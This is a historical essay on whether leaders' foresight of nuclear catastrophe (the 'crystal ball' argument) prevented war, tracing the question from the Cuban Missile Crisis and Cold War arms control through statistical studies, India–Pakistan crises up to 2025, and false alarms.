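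Historians disagree about whether the Soviet commander, General Issa Pliyev, would have used his nuclear weapons. In September 1962 the defence ministry drafted an order letting him do so if the Americans attacked and he couldn't reach Moscow. The defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, never signed it, but General Anatoly Gribkov, who helped plan the operation, said thirty years later that commanders had received the same permission orally. The National Security Archive concludes that Soviet forces would almost certainly have fired nuclear weapons at a landing. *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations* (Kramer, 1995) argues that Pliyev never had the authority. On 22 and 25 October Malinovsky forbade any use without Moscow's permission, and when Pliyev asked on the 26th to prepare the short-range missiles, Moscow refused.

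On the 27th Malinovsky (1962) sent another order, the *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV*. The National Security Archive sees it as a sign that Moscow feared its officers might fire on their own. But Malinovsky wrote that he was "categorically" confirming the ban on firing without approval, which fits Kramer's account of earlier bans. Kramer is probably right about the orders. But they matter less than they seem to, because even he accepts that no technical lock would have stopped a launch, and an invasion would have tested the orders more severely than anything that happened.

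The case of the submarine B-59 is less clear. Four Soviet submarines had sailed for Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. On 27 October American warships found B-59 and dropped practice depth charges to signal it to surface, a procedure Kennedy had discussed with his advisers. Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, shows that American forces did not know about the nuclear torpedoes.

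Mozgovoi (2002), in *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots*, reports the account of Vadim Orlov, a radio officer on the submarine B-59. Orlov said that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, shouted that they would "blast them now" and die doing it, then calmed down, consulted Vasily Arkhipov and another officer, and decided to surface. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines, gave a different account in an interview that the National Security Archive (2022) reports. In Ketov's account, B-59 had already surfaced, and American planes were flying low over it with searchlights and guns firing. Savitsky thought that war had begun and called for a dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalman and his equipment blocked the stairs. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were only signalling and called Savitsky back.

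Neither Orlov nor Ketov witnessed the exchange on the conning tower. Arkhipov did, but when he spoke about it in 1997 he was angry at what he saw as an attack on the navy's good name. He described the lights and the gunfire, and said only that a captain in that position could have dived and assumed he was at war. Engelsberg Ideas' *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis* dismisses the story as contradictory oral history and accepts one historian's view that the chance of nuclear war was "exceedingly small". Savranskaya thinks that bad communications and failing equipment might have led the commanders to consider using their torpedoes more than once. Two accounts that disagree about whether the submarine was under water cannot support a firm estimate of the risk. Whatever the risk was, what Kennedy and Khrushchev foresaw about nuclear war would not have helped a tired captain tell a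 signal from an attack.

The two leaders did not fully control even the events they could see. Soviet rules did not allow crews to shoot down a plane that was not attacking, so Kennedy's advisers were wrong to see the downing of the U-2 as a deliberate escalation. Khrushchev misread it too, thinking that the Cuban leader, Fidel Castro, had ordered it.

Castro's conduct is hard to reconcile with the crystal ball argument, because he urged a nuclear strike even though he could foresee the consequences for his island. On 26 October he cabled Khrushchev to recommend that the Soviet Union launch one against the United States if the Americans invaded Cuba. Anastas Mikoyan, the Soviet deputy premier, went to Havana in November and was taken aback when the Cubans said they were willing to "die beautifully". Moscow had planned to leave the smaller nuclear weapons in Cuba and train Cubans to operate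 them, but Mikoyan decided that this was too risky. He told Castro that an unpublished Soviet law forbade such transfers, and had the warheads shipped home on 1 December. American intelligence never detected them.

### The agreements, and two explanations for them

Over the next seventeen years the two governments negotiated more limits than anyone had managed since 1945.

| Year | Agreement | What it did |
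|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Hotline | Set up a direct teleprinter link between Moscow and Washington |
| 1963 | Limited Test Ban Treaty | Banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground |
| 1968 | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Barred nuclear states from passing on the weapons and other members from acquiring them |
| 1971 | Accidents Measures Agreement | Required each side to warn the other of accidents that might start a war |
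| 1972 | Incidents at Sea Agreement | Set rules for warships and aircraft operating near each other |
| 1972 | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Limited each side to two small areas defended against missiles |
| 1972 | Interim Agreement on offensive arms | Froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years |
| 1979 | SALT II | Set equal ceilings on missile launchers and bombers, but never took effect |

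One explanation, from Nye, is that governments often learn in jumps, from crises, and that both leaders drew lessons about cooperation from having come so close to war. He thinks nuclear war was less likely in 1963 precisely because it had been so likely in 1962. The odds of war in successive years are therefore not independent.

The hotline fits this explanation best. On 26 October the American embassy in Moscow needed more than two hours to translate Khrushchev's letter and start sending it. The next morning Kennedy's advisers weren't sure whether the demand on the news wire was the same letter or a new one. The test ban also fits, since it followed within ten months, soon after a conciliatory speech by Kennedy at American University. But the two sides had been negotiating about tests since 1958, and public alarm about fallout was older than that, so the crisis probably sped up an agreement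 that already had support.

Kramer finds that the crisis also made Soviet leaders more determined not to share control of their warheads in Eastern Europe with the governments there. This helps explain Soviet support for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because a government that had already refused to leave warheads with Castro gave up little by promising not to hand them to anyone else.

The other explanation is mutual vulnerability, which Boudreaux and colleagues used to explain the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the study that Hatz reviews. The timing of the arms limits is stronger evidence for it. The first limits on missiles came ten years after the crisis, when the Soviet Union had spent the decade building and had roughly caught up. If fright had been enough, they should have come soon after 1962. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty also preserved the vulnerability, since each side agreed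 to leave nearly all its cities undefended.

Kennedy felt vulnerable in 1962 even though the Soviet Union could have hit only a few American cities. A few weapons were enough to make governments hold back from using them and, with luck, from escalating. Limits on building weapons seem to have required rough equality as well, so that neither government gave up a lead or accepted a permanent disadvantage. Non-proliferation agreements came sooner because the superpowers were mainly restraining other countries.

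The United States and the Soviet Union set only loose limits on their own arsenals. The 1972 SALT I agreement limited launchers but not warheads, so both sides put several warheads on individual missiles and their stockpiles kept growing. President Jimmy Carter and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed SALT II in June 1979. Soviet troops entered Afghanistan six months later. Carter then asked the Senate to postpone its vote on the treaty, and the vote never took place.

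## 1979 to 1991: the crystal ball argument is stated and disputed

Relations between the superpowers worsened after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Carter promised to defend the Persian Gulf, and Congress argued over expensive ways of protecting American missiles from a surprise attack. No American president met a Soviet leader between June 1979 and November 1985. Millions of people marched for a freeze on nuclear weapons, and the campaigner Helen Caldicott said that the buildup made nuclear war a mathematical certainty.

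Derek Bok, the president of Harvard, asked five professors and a graduate student to analyse the problem. Their book, *Living with Nuclear Weapons* (Carnesale, Doty and colleagues, 1983), explained it for readers with no technical training and angered people who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. Nye, one of the five professors, had wondered whether his work running non-proliferation policy for Carter was morally justified, so he taught a seminar on the question and published the result in 1986 as *Nuclear Ethics*.

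Nye restated the book's argument in 2023. If the leaders of August 1914 had looked into a crystal ball and seen 1918, with tens of millions dead, four empires destroyed and their own thrones gone, they might not have gone to war.

It isn't certain which of the two books used the image first. Nye places it in *Nuclear Ethics*, but he had helped to write the 1983 book, so the group may have thought of it earlier. The idea is older than both books. McGeorge Bundy wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 1969 that any real political leader would recognize in advance that a decision bringing one hydrogen bomb down on one of his own cities would be a catastrophic blunder. In 1981 the political scientist Kenneth Waltz used the example of 1914. Fraser, writing for the British Academy, traces the belief that superweapons prevent wars to the nineteenth century. People who held it then were wrong about the weapons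 they knew, so anyone making the argument has to show that nuclear weapons are different.

The leaders of 1914 may also have foreseen more than the comparison suggests. An essay in The New York Review of Books points out that Europe had prepared for a big war for thirty years and that the war began much as the generals had planned, yet the leaders were amazed. The historian Barbara Tuchman, whom FAS's *President’s Message* quotes, thought that people on all sides failed "to act upon what they suspected to be true." If so, a crystal ball would have had to make the leaders' suspicions impossible to ignore. That would be hard for any information to do, though a picture of their own ruin might have done it.

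Kennedy liked to ask his colleagues what had caused the First World War and then quote the German chancellor's answer, "Ah, if we only knew" (Allison 2014, *Just How Likely Is Another World War?*). During the missile crisis he changed several decisions to avoid repeating the mistakes of 1914. So his caution came partly from the memory of a war fought without nuclear weapons.

### Why a nuclear war is easier to foresee

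Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, gave the fullest explanation of the difference. Before an ordinary war, each government must guess who will win, and the guess depends on the strength of both armies, the loyalty of allies and much else. The sociologist Georg Simmel observed that the two sides often learn their relative strength only by fighting. In 1914 France and Germany thought they were about equally strong, and both still hoped to win. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 in the hope that several unlikely things would all happen, including Germany defeating the Soviet Union and the Americans losing the will to fight.

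A government that goes to war with conventional weapons expects to survive defeat. With nuclear weapons, Waltz says, it worries about survival, and it can foresee this danger without knowing much. Suppose a general believes the enemy has 100 divisions when it has 120. That mistake could turn an expected victory into a defeat. The same mistake about warheads hardly matters, because a leader who expects to lose 100 cities will behave much like one who expects to lose 120. Waltz thinks even a choice between losing two cities and losing ten would make leaders stop weighing the risk and look for a way out. Leaders don't need to resolve the impact uncertainty as long as every plausible outcome is unbearable.

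New inventions upset this forecast less than they upset forecasts of ordinary war. When Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, its longer range and heavier guns made older battleships obsolete. A better missile does not make the other side's missiles useless, because missiles don't have to fight each other and only have to survive an attack.

Waltz also attributed peace to there being only two great powers. He argued that each then always knows who threatens it, and neither depends much on allies who might desert. The Cold War had both two great powers and nuclear weapons, which makes his evidence harder to interpret. Some of the clarity he credits to the weapons may have come from the number of rivals.

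In *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, argued that nuclear war differs from earlier wars in three ways. It would be enormously more destructive, neither side would escape the destruction, and it could all happen within days or hours. The second difference matters most to his argument. Britain came out of the Second World War worse off than it went in, but better off than if it had let the Nazis have what they wanted, so fighting made sense. After a full nuclear war, no country would be better off than if it had made the concessions that would have avoided the war.

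The speed matters because leaders in a slow war can learn as they go. If the fighting does more harm than they expected, they can open negotiations, though these often fail, as they did in both world wars. A nuclear war might not leave time for that, so leaders would have to understand the harm it would do before it started.

People in government did not all reason this way. Jervis quotes a secret 1972 White House memorandum calling for enough forces to ensure that the United States came out of a nuclear war in noticeably better shape than the Soviet Union. The psychiatrist Jerome Frank (1986), in *The Nuclear Arms Race and the Psychology of Power*, attributes such thinking to habit. He argues that leaders knew how destructive nuclear weapons were but treated them as larger versions of the old ones, partly because they kept using words like "superiority" and "margin of safety". Having more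 conventional weapons had made a country stronger, but he thought that once each side could destroy the other several times over, additional nuclear weapons gave only an appearance of strength. This would explain how the same officials could dread a nuclear war and ask for more missiles, but so would competition for budgets, which Frank also mentions.

### What leaders did not know

The crystal ball shows what a nuclear war would do, but not which step would start one. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that this uncertainty helps deterrence work. A government can't easily convince others that it would start a nuclear war on purpose over a place like Berlin, because that would destroy its own country. But it can convince them that it would do something that might get out of hand. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance."

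Suppose, to take invented numbers, that winning a dispute is worth 10 to each side and that each would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. Neither would choose the war, but either might take a step with a half per cent chance of leading to it, because the expected loss is only 5. The most that either would accept is a 1 per cent chance. If each would lose 10,000 in the war, the limit drops to a tenth of a per cent. Leaders therefore run smaller risks when the disaster is worse, as long as they see it clearly, but they will still run some risk for anything they care about. If the dispute is worth 30 to one side, that side can accept three times as much risk as its rival.

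Some historical evidence suggests that doubt about escalation restrains people. Alexander George and Richard Smoke studied cases in which one state challenged another's attempt to deter it. Jervis quotes their finding that, with very few exceptions, the challengers believed they could calculate the risks and control the unacceptable ones. Nuclear weapons make that belief harder to hold. When Kennedy heard during the missile crisis that an American U-2 had strayed over the Soviet Union, he remarked, "There is always some so-and-so who doesn't get the word." He was careful both because he was sure what a war would do and because he was unsure whether his orders could prevent one.

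In Schelling's account, leaders create and use risk, whereas Bundy's existential deterrence, a term he introduced in 1983, requires nobody to do anything. Nye calls the first calculated deterrence and the second inherent deterrence. The difference affects how many weapons a country needs. If caution comes from the mere existence of the weapons, a government has little reason to match its rival missile for missile or prepare elaborate threats.

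Nye thinks the problem is harder to solve than that, because of what he calls the usability paradox. Weapons that nobody could use would deter nobody, but weapons that are easy to use make war more likely. The United States kept a truck-mounted nuclear rocket, the Honest John, from 1954 to 1982, and in the 1970s it developed a neutron bomb to kill people without destroying cities. Such weapons make threats more believable, but they also tempt governments to treat nuclear weapons as normal, and commanders could more easily lose control of them.

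Nye says that accidents or careless handling can also break the crystal ball. James Blight, who had worked on the transcripts of the missile crisis with Bundy, called his 1990 book on the crisis *The shattered crystal ball*. Opponents of deterrence argued that even a small yearly risk must end in war sooner or later. With an independent 1 per cent chance of war in every forty-year period, the chance of a war within eight thousand years would be about 87 per cent (Nye gives 99). But the opponents' conclusion assumes that the risk stays the same. If it began at 1 per cent a year and halved every year, the total for all time would stay below 2 per cent. Nye replies that leaders who have had a fright can bring the risk down, but he does not show that they keep doing so after the fright wears off.

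*Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a review in The National Interest of a later edition of Waltz's case for the spread of nuclear weapons, argues that leaders can also see that their rivals are afraid. Waltz imagines an attacker who is deterred by the likely retaliation, but wars often begin because neither side gives way. In 1939 Hitler wanted Britain to back down over Poland, not to fight, and Britain hoped that he would back down instead. If each of two nuclear powers is sure that the other will be too frightened to fight, both can go on refusing to compromise. Dean Rusk, Kennedy's secretary of state, said in 1961 that one of the quickest ways to have a nuclear war was to persuade both sides that neither would fight.

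Khrushchev's behaviour over Berlin fits this criticism better than it fits Waltz's argument. So does the hardening of Soviet policy that the reviewer notes after the Soviet Union got the bomb in 1949. *The Nuclear Seduction*, which examined the Cold War's crises in poorer countries, likewise concluded that leaders on both sides had knowingly taken steps that could have led to nuclear war. None of this refutes the claim that leaders stop short of using nuclear weapons when they can foresee the results.

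### Would the memory of the world wars have been enough?

In *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons*, published in the same 1988 journal issue as Jervis's reply, the American political scientist John Mueller argued that nuclear weapons had little to do with the peace. He thought four other things would have prevented a third world war. People remembered the second, which killed some 50 million. The two strongest powers had won it and were fairly content with the result. Soviet ideology favoured revolution and subversion over large wars. And both sides believed that a small war could easily grow into a big one. Mueller compared nuclear war to a jump from a fiftieth floor and the Second World War to a jump from the fifth. The higher jump is more terrifying, he argued, but hardly anyone who enjoys life will try either.

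Mueller's evidence about the Soviet Union is strong. Stalin had seen what American industry could do, since the United States had sent his army 409,526 trucks and about half a pound of food per soldier for every day of the war. Even if he had overrun Western Europe, he could not have stopped the Americans from rearming and coming back. Averell Harriman, a former American ambassador in Moscow, thought Stalin was determined never to go through another long world war. Khrushchev's private letter to Kennedy in October 1962 also fits, because he wrote about the two wars he had lived through as well as the one he feared.

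Around 1950 some Americans seem to have feared a repeat of the Second World War more than they feared the atomic bomb. General Omar Bradley opposed an early attack on the Soviet Union because he expected it to lead to another long and bloody war.

Mueller returned to the subject in 2018 with archival evidence. He quotes the historian Vojtech Mastny, who found that every war plan of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet military alliance, assumed that NATO would attack first. Military planners usually assume that the other side will start the war, so the plans are weaker evidence than Mueller wants. Still, Mastny knew the documents well, and he concluded that deterrence was irrelevant because the Soviet leaders did not want to start a war.

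People also remembered the First World War, yet they fought another one twenty-one years later. Mueller answers that most countries had learned from the first. If Britain, France, the Soviet Union and the United States had been the only countries able to start a second world war, it would probably never have happened. The countries that started it wanted more territory, and after 1945 they could no longer start another.

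Jervis agreed that Hitler was exceptional and that the Soviet Union was basically satisfied, but he disputed the comparison with the two floors. He pointed out that the Second World War destroyed the German and Japanese regimes, but most Germans and Japanese survived it, and their children have done well. The Allies were not destroyed. A leader could therefore conclude that the winners had gained something from the war, and Jervis thought the Soviet leaders may have seen their own victory that way because it brought them so much power.

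He also doubted that everyone would go on expecting a long war. Germany won quickly in 1940, and Israel did so in 1967. Without nuclear weapons, each side would have kept looking for a way to win quickly, and one might have thought it had found it. Even satisfied states have fought because each felt unsafe while the other was armed.

I think many readers will find Jervis more convincing on what might have happened over forty years, and Mueller more convincing on what Soviet leaders wanted in any particular year. Mueller accepts that nuclear weapons probably gave some extra protection against a reckless leader or an unusually bad crisis. Nobody can rerun the Cold War without nuclear weapons, and when several causes are each enough to keep the peace, we can learn little about any one of them from the fact that peace held.

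The two men agree more than their titles suggest. Mueller also thinks that leaders held back because they could foresee a disaster, but he thinks they foresaw a repeat of one they had already lived through. He too thinks that uncertainty about whether a war would escalate is much of what restrains leaders. He notes that people have attacked nuclear powers or their interests where they did not expect the fighting to spread, as in Korea, Algeria and the Falkland Islands. A clear picture of nuclear war does little to restrain someone who doesn't expect their next step to lead to one.

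### Reagan and the vivid picture

Psychological research gives some reason to think that a vivid picture of disaster moves people more than a number does. In 1973, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the availability heuristic, in which people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. In one experiment, people listened to a list of names with slightly fewer women than men, but the women were more famous. Most listeners thought they had heard more women's names.

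In 1987 Paul Slovic, another psychologist, summed up a decade of research on how people judge dangers. Much of their judgment depended on how much they dreaded a danger and how unknown it seemed. People dread a danger if it seems uncontrollable and could kill a great many people at once. They regard it as unknown if it is new, hard to observe and slow to do harm. Nuclear weapons and nuclear power scored highest on dread, and the more people dreaded a danger, the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it. Experts' ratings of risk mostly followed the number of deaths they expected in a year.

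Frank thought political leaders were quite different from the people in these studies. He argued that they reach the top because they are optimistic and can tolerate fear and other people's suffering. Appeals to fear and pity therefore do not move them, he said, and they dismiss those who make such appeals as cowards and sentimentalists. He noted that marches by millions of people had made no appreciable difference to the arms race. His view of leaders was a psychiatrist's judgement, which he had not tested on any leader.

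Reagan is a good test case because he saw several vivid pictures of nuclear war in the autumn of 1983. On 10 October he watched a recording of *The Day After*, a television film in which nuclear missiles destroy Kansas City and the survivors in a nearby town slowly die. He wrote in his diary that it was very effective and left him "greatly depressed," and that the country must do all it could "to have a deterrent & to see there is never a nuclear war." So the film strengthened both his wish never to use the weapons and his wish to keep building them.

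That autumn he also attended a briefing on the American war plan, and in his diary he called it "a most sobering experience." In his 1990 memoirs, he wrote that some people at the Pentagon still claimed a nuclear war was winnable, and that he thought they were crazy.

In early November, NATO practised the procedures for launching nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83, and some Soviet forces went on alert. An American intelligence review in 1990 concluded that the Soviet leaders may really have feared an attack, but some historians who have since studied Eastern European records think the fear was much milder. Reagan probably learned most of what he knew about Soviet reactions to the exercise in the following months, but he had already written in his diary on 18 November that the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that the United States ought to tell them it had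 no such intention. In his memoirs, he recalled his surprise at finding that Soviet leaders were genuinely afraid of America. So for nearly three years, the American president had lacked part of the shared knowledge that the crystal ball argument depends on.

On 16 January 1984 Reagan gave a much more conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union. The political scientist Beth Fischer has argued that the events of that autumn caused the change. The timing fits, but Reagan had said in a radio address in April 1982, eighteen months before he saw the film, that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought." In February 1983 he had invited the Soviet ambassador to the White House for a long private talk. By 1984 he also believed that his military buildup had put him in a strong negotiating position, and an election was coming. The film and the briefing probably added urgency to a view he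 already held.

They did not make Reagan build fewer weapons. American medium-range missiles began to arrive in West Germany three days after ABC broadcast the film on 20 November. In 1985 Reagan told Congress, in a passage that Frank quotes, that delaying the MX, a new long-range missile, would show the Soviet Union that America lacked resolve. He was also funding research on a missile shield, the Strategic Defense Initiative, which he had announced in March 1983. A leader who can see that a nuclear war would destroy his country might give up weapons, but he might also try to defend against other countries' weapons. Frank objected that such a shield would have to be almost perfect, and that no defence against any weapon had ever been that good.

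About 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*. Several groups of researchers questioned people before and after the broadcast, and generally found that the film made viewers think and worry more about nuclear war but changed their opinions about defence policy and arms control very little. This is less surprising than it seemed at the time, because most viewers already knew that a nuclear war would be terrible, and the film did not show whether a freeze or a stronger arsenal was more likely to prevent one. Supporters of either policy could find reasons for it in the film, as Reagan did.

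Reagan met Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, at Geneva in November 1985, and their joint statement repeated Reagan's sentence that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Nye counts this as the first formal acknowledgement of the nuclear taboo. The statement contained nothing new about the effects of the weapons, and the leaders who had met in the same city thirty years earlier would have agreed with it. But the two governments then restrained the building of weapons as well. In 1987 they agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, including those that had reached West Germany in 1983, and in 1991 they signed a treaty that cut their long-range weapons.

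Reagan knew as much about nuclear war in 1983 as in 1987, so vivid knowledge cannot explain the timing. Gorbachev can explain more of it. He wanted to spend less on weapons and was willing to give up more missiles than the Americans did. He also let American inspectors into Soviet missile bases, which Stalin's government would not have accepted in 1946.

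## 1991 to 2026: archives, statistics and surveys test the claim

The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991 without having fought a war with the United States. Since the Cold War alone could not show why, researchers spent the next thirty-five years looking for other evidence. They compared thousands of pairs of countries, read declassified accident reports and asked ordinary people whether they would approve of a nuclear strike. They could also study another pair of nuclear rivals, India and Pakistan, which both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998.

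### Counting wars

The statistical studies mostly count dyad-years. A dyad-year is one pair of countries in one year, so France and Brazil in 1970 and 1971 make two. For each dyad-year, the researcher records whether both countries had nuclear weapons and whether they went to war, then compares how often war occurred when both had the weapons and when they did not.

Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, found that the odds of war dropped steeply when both countries had nuclear weapons, but that disputes and wars became more likely when only one did. Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, used different methods and found that pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight wars. They also found it odd that the earlier result implied such pairs were some 2.7 million times less likely to fight.

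There is little data to work with. *Separation and Rare Events* (Beiser-McGrath 2020) tabulates Rauchhaus's data, which include 62 wars in the 454,814 dyad-years in which at least one country lacked nuclear weapons, and none in the 805 in which both had them. When one group contains no wars, standard methods put no sensible limit on the size of the effect, so an estimate in the millions is possible. But at the larger group's rate, 805 dyad-years would produce only about 0.11 of a war, so finding none would be unsurprising even if nuclear weapons made no difference.

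A common fix for a zero count is to add half a case to every cell of the table. The nuclear pairs, which recorded no wars, then have half a war in 806 dyad-years, about four and a half times the rate for other pairs. (Beiser-McGrath, working from rounded rates, gets six times.) If the 1999 Kargil conflict between India and Pakistan, which killed more than 1,000 people, were counted as a war between nuclear powers, the rate for nuclear pairs would be nine times the rate for other pairs.

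The choice of comparison is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*, object that these studies give Botswana and Costa Rica as much weight as India and Pakistan. If nuclear rivals without the weapons would fight ten times as often as an ordinary pair, the 805 dyad-years should have produced about one war, and there would be a one in three chance of seeing none. If they would fight a hundred times as often, there should have been about eleven wars, and their absence would be strong evidence for the crystal ball argument. To choose between those assumptions, we have to guess what the rivals would have done without the bomb, which is what Mueller and Jervis were arguing about. Many nuclear pairs are also friends, such as Britain and France. Of the 44 nuclear pairs in Bailo and Goldsmith's data, 25 had no conflict between 1954 and 2010.

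Researchers have somewhat better evidence on how other countries treat a nuclear state. Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Nuclear weapons as shields*, looked at all international crises from 1945 to 2000 and found that the opponents of nuclear states were slower to turn to violence, though crises were about as common. Bell and Miller had found that a nuclear state gets into more low-level disputes with states that lack the weapons. Suh (2023), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, reanalysed their data and found that this result was fragile, but that countries did start fewer disputes with nuclear states. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, found that pairs of nuclear states are significantly more likely to fight each other indirectly. Some of the fighting that nuclear rivals avoid with each other may therefore happen in other countries.

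### Small wars between nuclear states

In 1965 the American political scientist Glenn Snyder described what scholars now call the stability–instability paradox. If two states are sure that neither will start a nuclear war, each can fight a smaller war with less fear of the consequences. A clear view of the worst outcome could therefore make lesser violence look safe. Jervis doubted this, because a state that starts a small war cannot be sure of keeping it small.

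Robert Powell's 2015 model, which Bailo and Goldsmith use, allows for both ideas. A challenger decides how much conventional force to use. More force improves its chance of winning but also raises the chance that the fighting turns nuclear. A strong country therefore has a reason to hold back part of its army, and a weaker one that cares more about the dispute can start a fight it would otherwise lose.

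Pakistan seems to have tried this in the spring of 1999. Its soldiers, posing as Kashmiri militants, occupied mountain heights near Kargil on the Indian side of the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir. From there they could threaten the road that supplies India's troops in Ladakh. India fought uphill for weeks to remove them and lost two aircraft and a helicopter, but its cabinet forbade its forces to cross the line. India had observed no such limit in the wars of 1965 and 1971. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Conditional restraint*, India never gave the order to widen the war, even when its first attacks were failing. Pakistan's prime minister flew to Washington for help in July. President Clinton told him to withdraw, and Pakistan gained nothing.

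Scholars disagree about why India held back. *Restraining Kargil* (Gerchicoff 2013) credits nuclear caution and uses Nye's crystal ball to explain it. V. P. Malik, India's army chief at the time, said that the politicians wanted international support. Sumit Ganguly, a specialist on the region, finds that implausible because the public was angry, an election was coming and the government had few qualms about force, so he infers that Pakistan's arsenal was the reason. Bailo and Goldsmith think the evidence cannot decide between these accounts, and they are probably right, since Ganguly reaches his answer by eliminating the alternatives. Whether the bomb encouraged Pakistan to attack is a separate question, and *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan*, published in War on the Rocks, argues that it did not.

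*Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* (Sood, 2026) follows the six crises since the tests. Sood, a former Indian diplomat, openly sides with India but records the nuclear signals from both countries.

| Crisis | Trigger | India's response | Nuclear signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Pakistani troops occupied heights near Kargil | Drove them out without crossing the Line of Control | A Pakistani official's hint; disputed reports of preparations |
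| 2001–02 | Gunmen attacked India's parliament | Massed troops on the border but did not invade | Missile tests and public hints on both sides |
| 2008 | Gunmen killed 174 people in Mumbai | Diplomatic pressure | Almost none |
| 2016 | Gunmen killed 19 soldiers at Uri | Sent raiders across the line for one night | None |
| 2019 | A suicide bomber killed 46 paramilitary troops | Bombed a camp in Pakistan, outside Kashmir | Pakistan publicised a meeting of its nuclear command |
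| 2025 | Gunmen killed 26 civilians near Pahalgam | Struck nine sites, and later nine airfields | Almost none |

In 2002, with nearly a million Indian and Pakistani soldiers facing each other, the Indian government considered invading Pakistan. Its national security adviser, Brajesh Mishra, said he had been fairly certain that Pakistan would threaten to use nuclear weapons if Indian troops crossed the border, and that all-out war would follow. Indian officials could anticipate this threat, so Pakistan hardly needed to make it. Mishra's account is one of the better pieces of evidence that foresight restrained escalation, though he gave it after the event.

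In 2025 India and Pakistan went much further. On 7 May, in a twenty-five-minute operation, India hit nine places that it linked to militant groups, then told the Pakistani army that it would stop there unless Pakistan escalated. Pakistan claimed to have shot down five Indian aircraft, which India denied. Pakistan then retaliated, and for three nights the two sides fired drones and missiles at each other. Pakistan said it had struck twenty-six targets, and on the morning of 10 May India attacked nine Pakistani airfields. The two governments agreed to a ceasefire that afternoon, after a series of telephone calls from Washington. The only nuclear alarm was a report that Pakistan's nuclear command would meet, which the country's defence minister denied.

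*How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century* (Perkovich, 2026) cites Indian and Pakistani analysts who found that neither side had made a nuclear threat or thought that the other had, although President Trump said that he had stopped a nuclear war. Neither government has used nuclear weapons in any of the six crises, but both have become less restrained about escalating since 2016, because each limited strike that ended safely made the next, larger one look safe. In 1999 India would not let its aircraft cross the Line of Control, and by 2025 it was firing missiles at airfields across Pakistan.

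The pattern is not general. Bailo and Goldsmith compared each of three pairs of rivals with a weighted mixture of other pairs that had a similar history of conflict but no nuclear stand-off. India and Pakistan fought more after both had the bomb than their comparison did. China and India did not, and neither, as far as the short record shows, did North Korea and the United States. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* adds that the Cold War alliances spent enormous sums on conventional forces because neither trusted the other to show restraint.

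### False alarms

During the 2019 crisis, Indian officials told Mike Pompeo, the American secretary of state, that Pakistan was preparing a nuclear attack, while Pakistan's army chief told another American official that India had moved first. Pompeo wrote that it took a few hours to persuade each side that the other was not preparing a nuclear attack. He may have exaggerated, but if he didn't, two cautious governments were both close to acting on a mistake.

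The crystal ball argument concerns a leader who is deciding whether to start a nuclear war. During a false alarm, the enemy appears to have already started one, so holding fire no longer seems to save the country. On 9 November 1979 the computers of the North American air defence command showed a massive Soviet missile attack, because data from an exercise had got into the live system. Fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked the satellites and radars, saw nothing and called off the alert. The following June a faulty 46-cent computer chip caused another false alarm.

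On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm, though by his own account he could not be sure. He reasoned that the Americans would not begin a war with five missiles, and the ground radars had not confirmed the launches. He was right, and the satellites had detected sunlight on high clouds.

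An example with invented numbers shows how much a leader's fear of war helps prevent a launch on a false alarm. Suppose such a launch would do 1,000 units of harm, and launching at once in a real attack, before the enemy destroys the missiles on the ground, is worth 50 units more than waiting. Launching then makes sense only if the leader is more than about 95 per cent sure that the attack is real. If the leader sees the disaster more clearly and puts the harm at 10,000, the required certainty rises to 99.5 per cent. Missiles on submarines raise it too, because a government that can retaliate later loses little by waiting.

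None of this makes the warning more accurate, and a false alarm is more convincing in a crisis than on a quiet day. Suppose the system is a thousand times more likely to report an attack when there is one than when there isn't. If a leader on a quiet day thinks the chance of an attack is one in a million, an alarm raises it to about one in a thousand. If a leader in a crisis already thinks the chance is one in a hundred, the same alarm raises it to 91 per cent. Leaders who accept a crisis because they trust themselves to stop in time therefore also make any fault in the warning system more dangerous.

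Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, used declassified military records to study these failures in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He compared two theories. One holds that organisations can run dangerous technology safely if they take enough care, train hard and build in backups. The other, which the sociologist Charles Perrow called normal accidents, holds that complicated systems whose parts quickly affect one another will sometimes fail in ways nobody planned for, and that backups add new ways to fail. Sagan chose the American nuclear forces as a hard test for Perrow's theory because they had an excellent safety record, and he found more support for the theory than he had expected.

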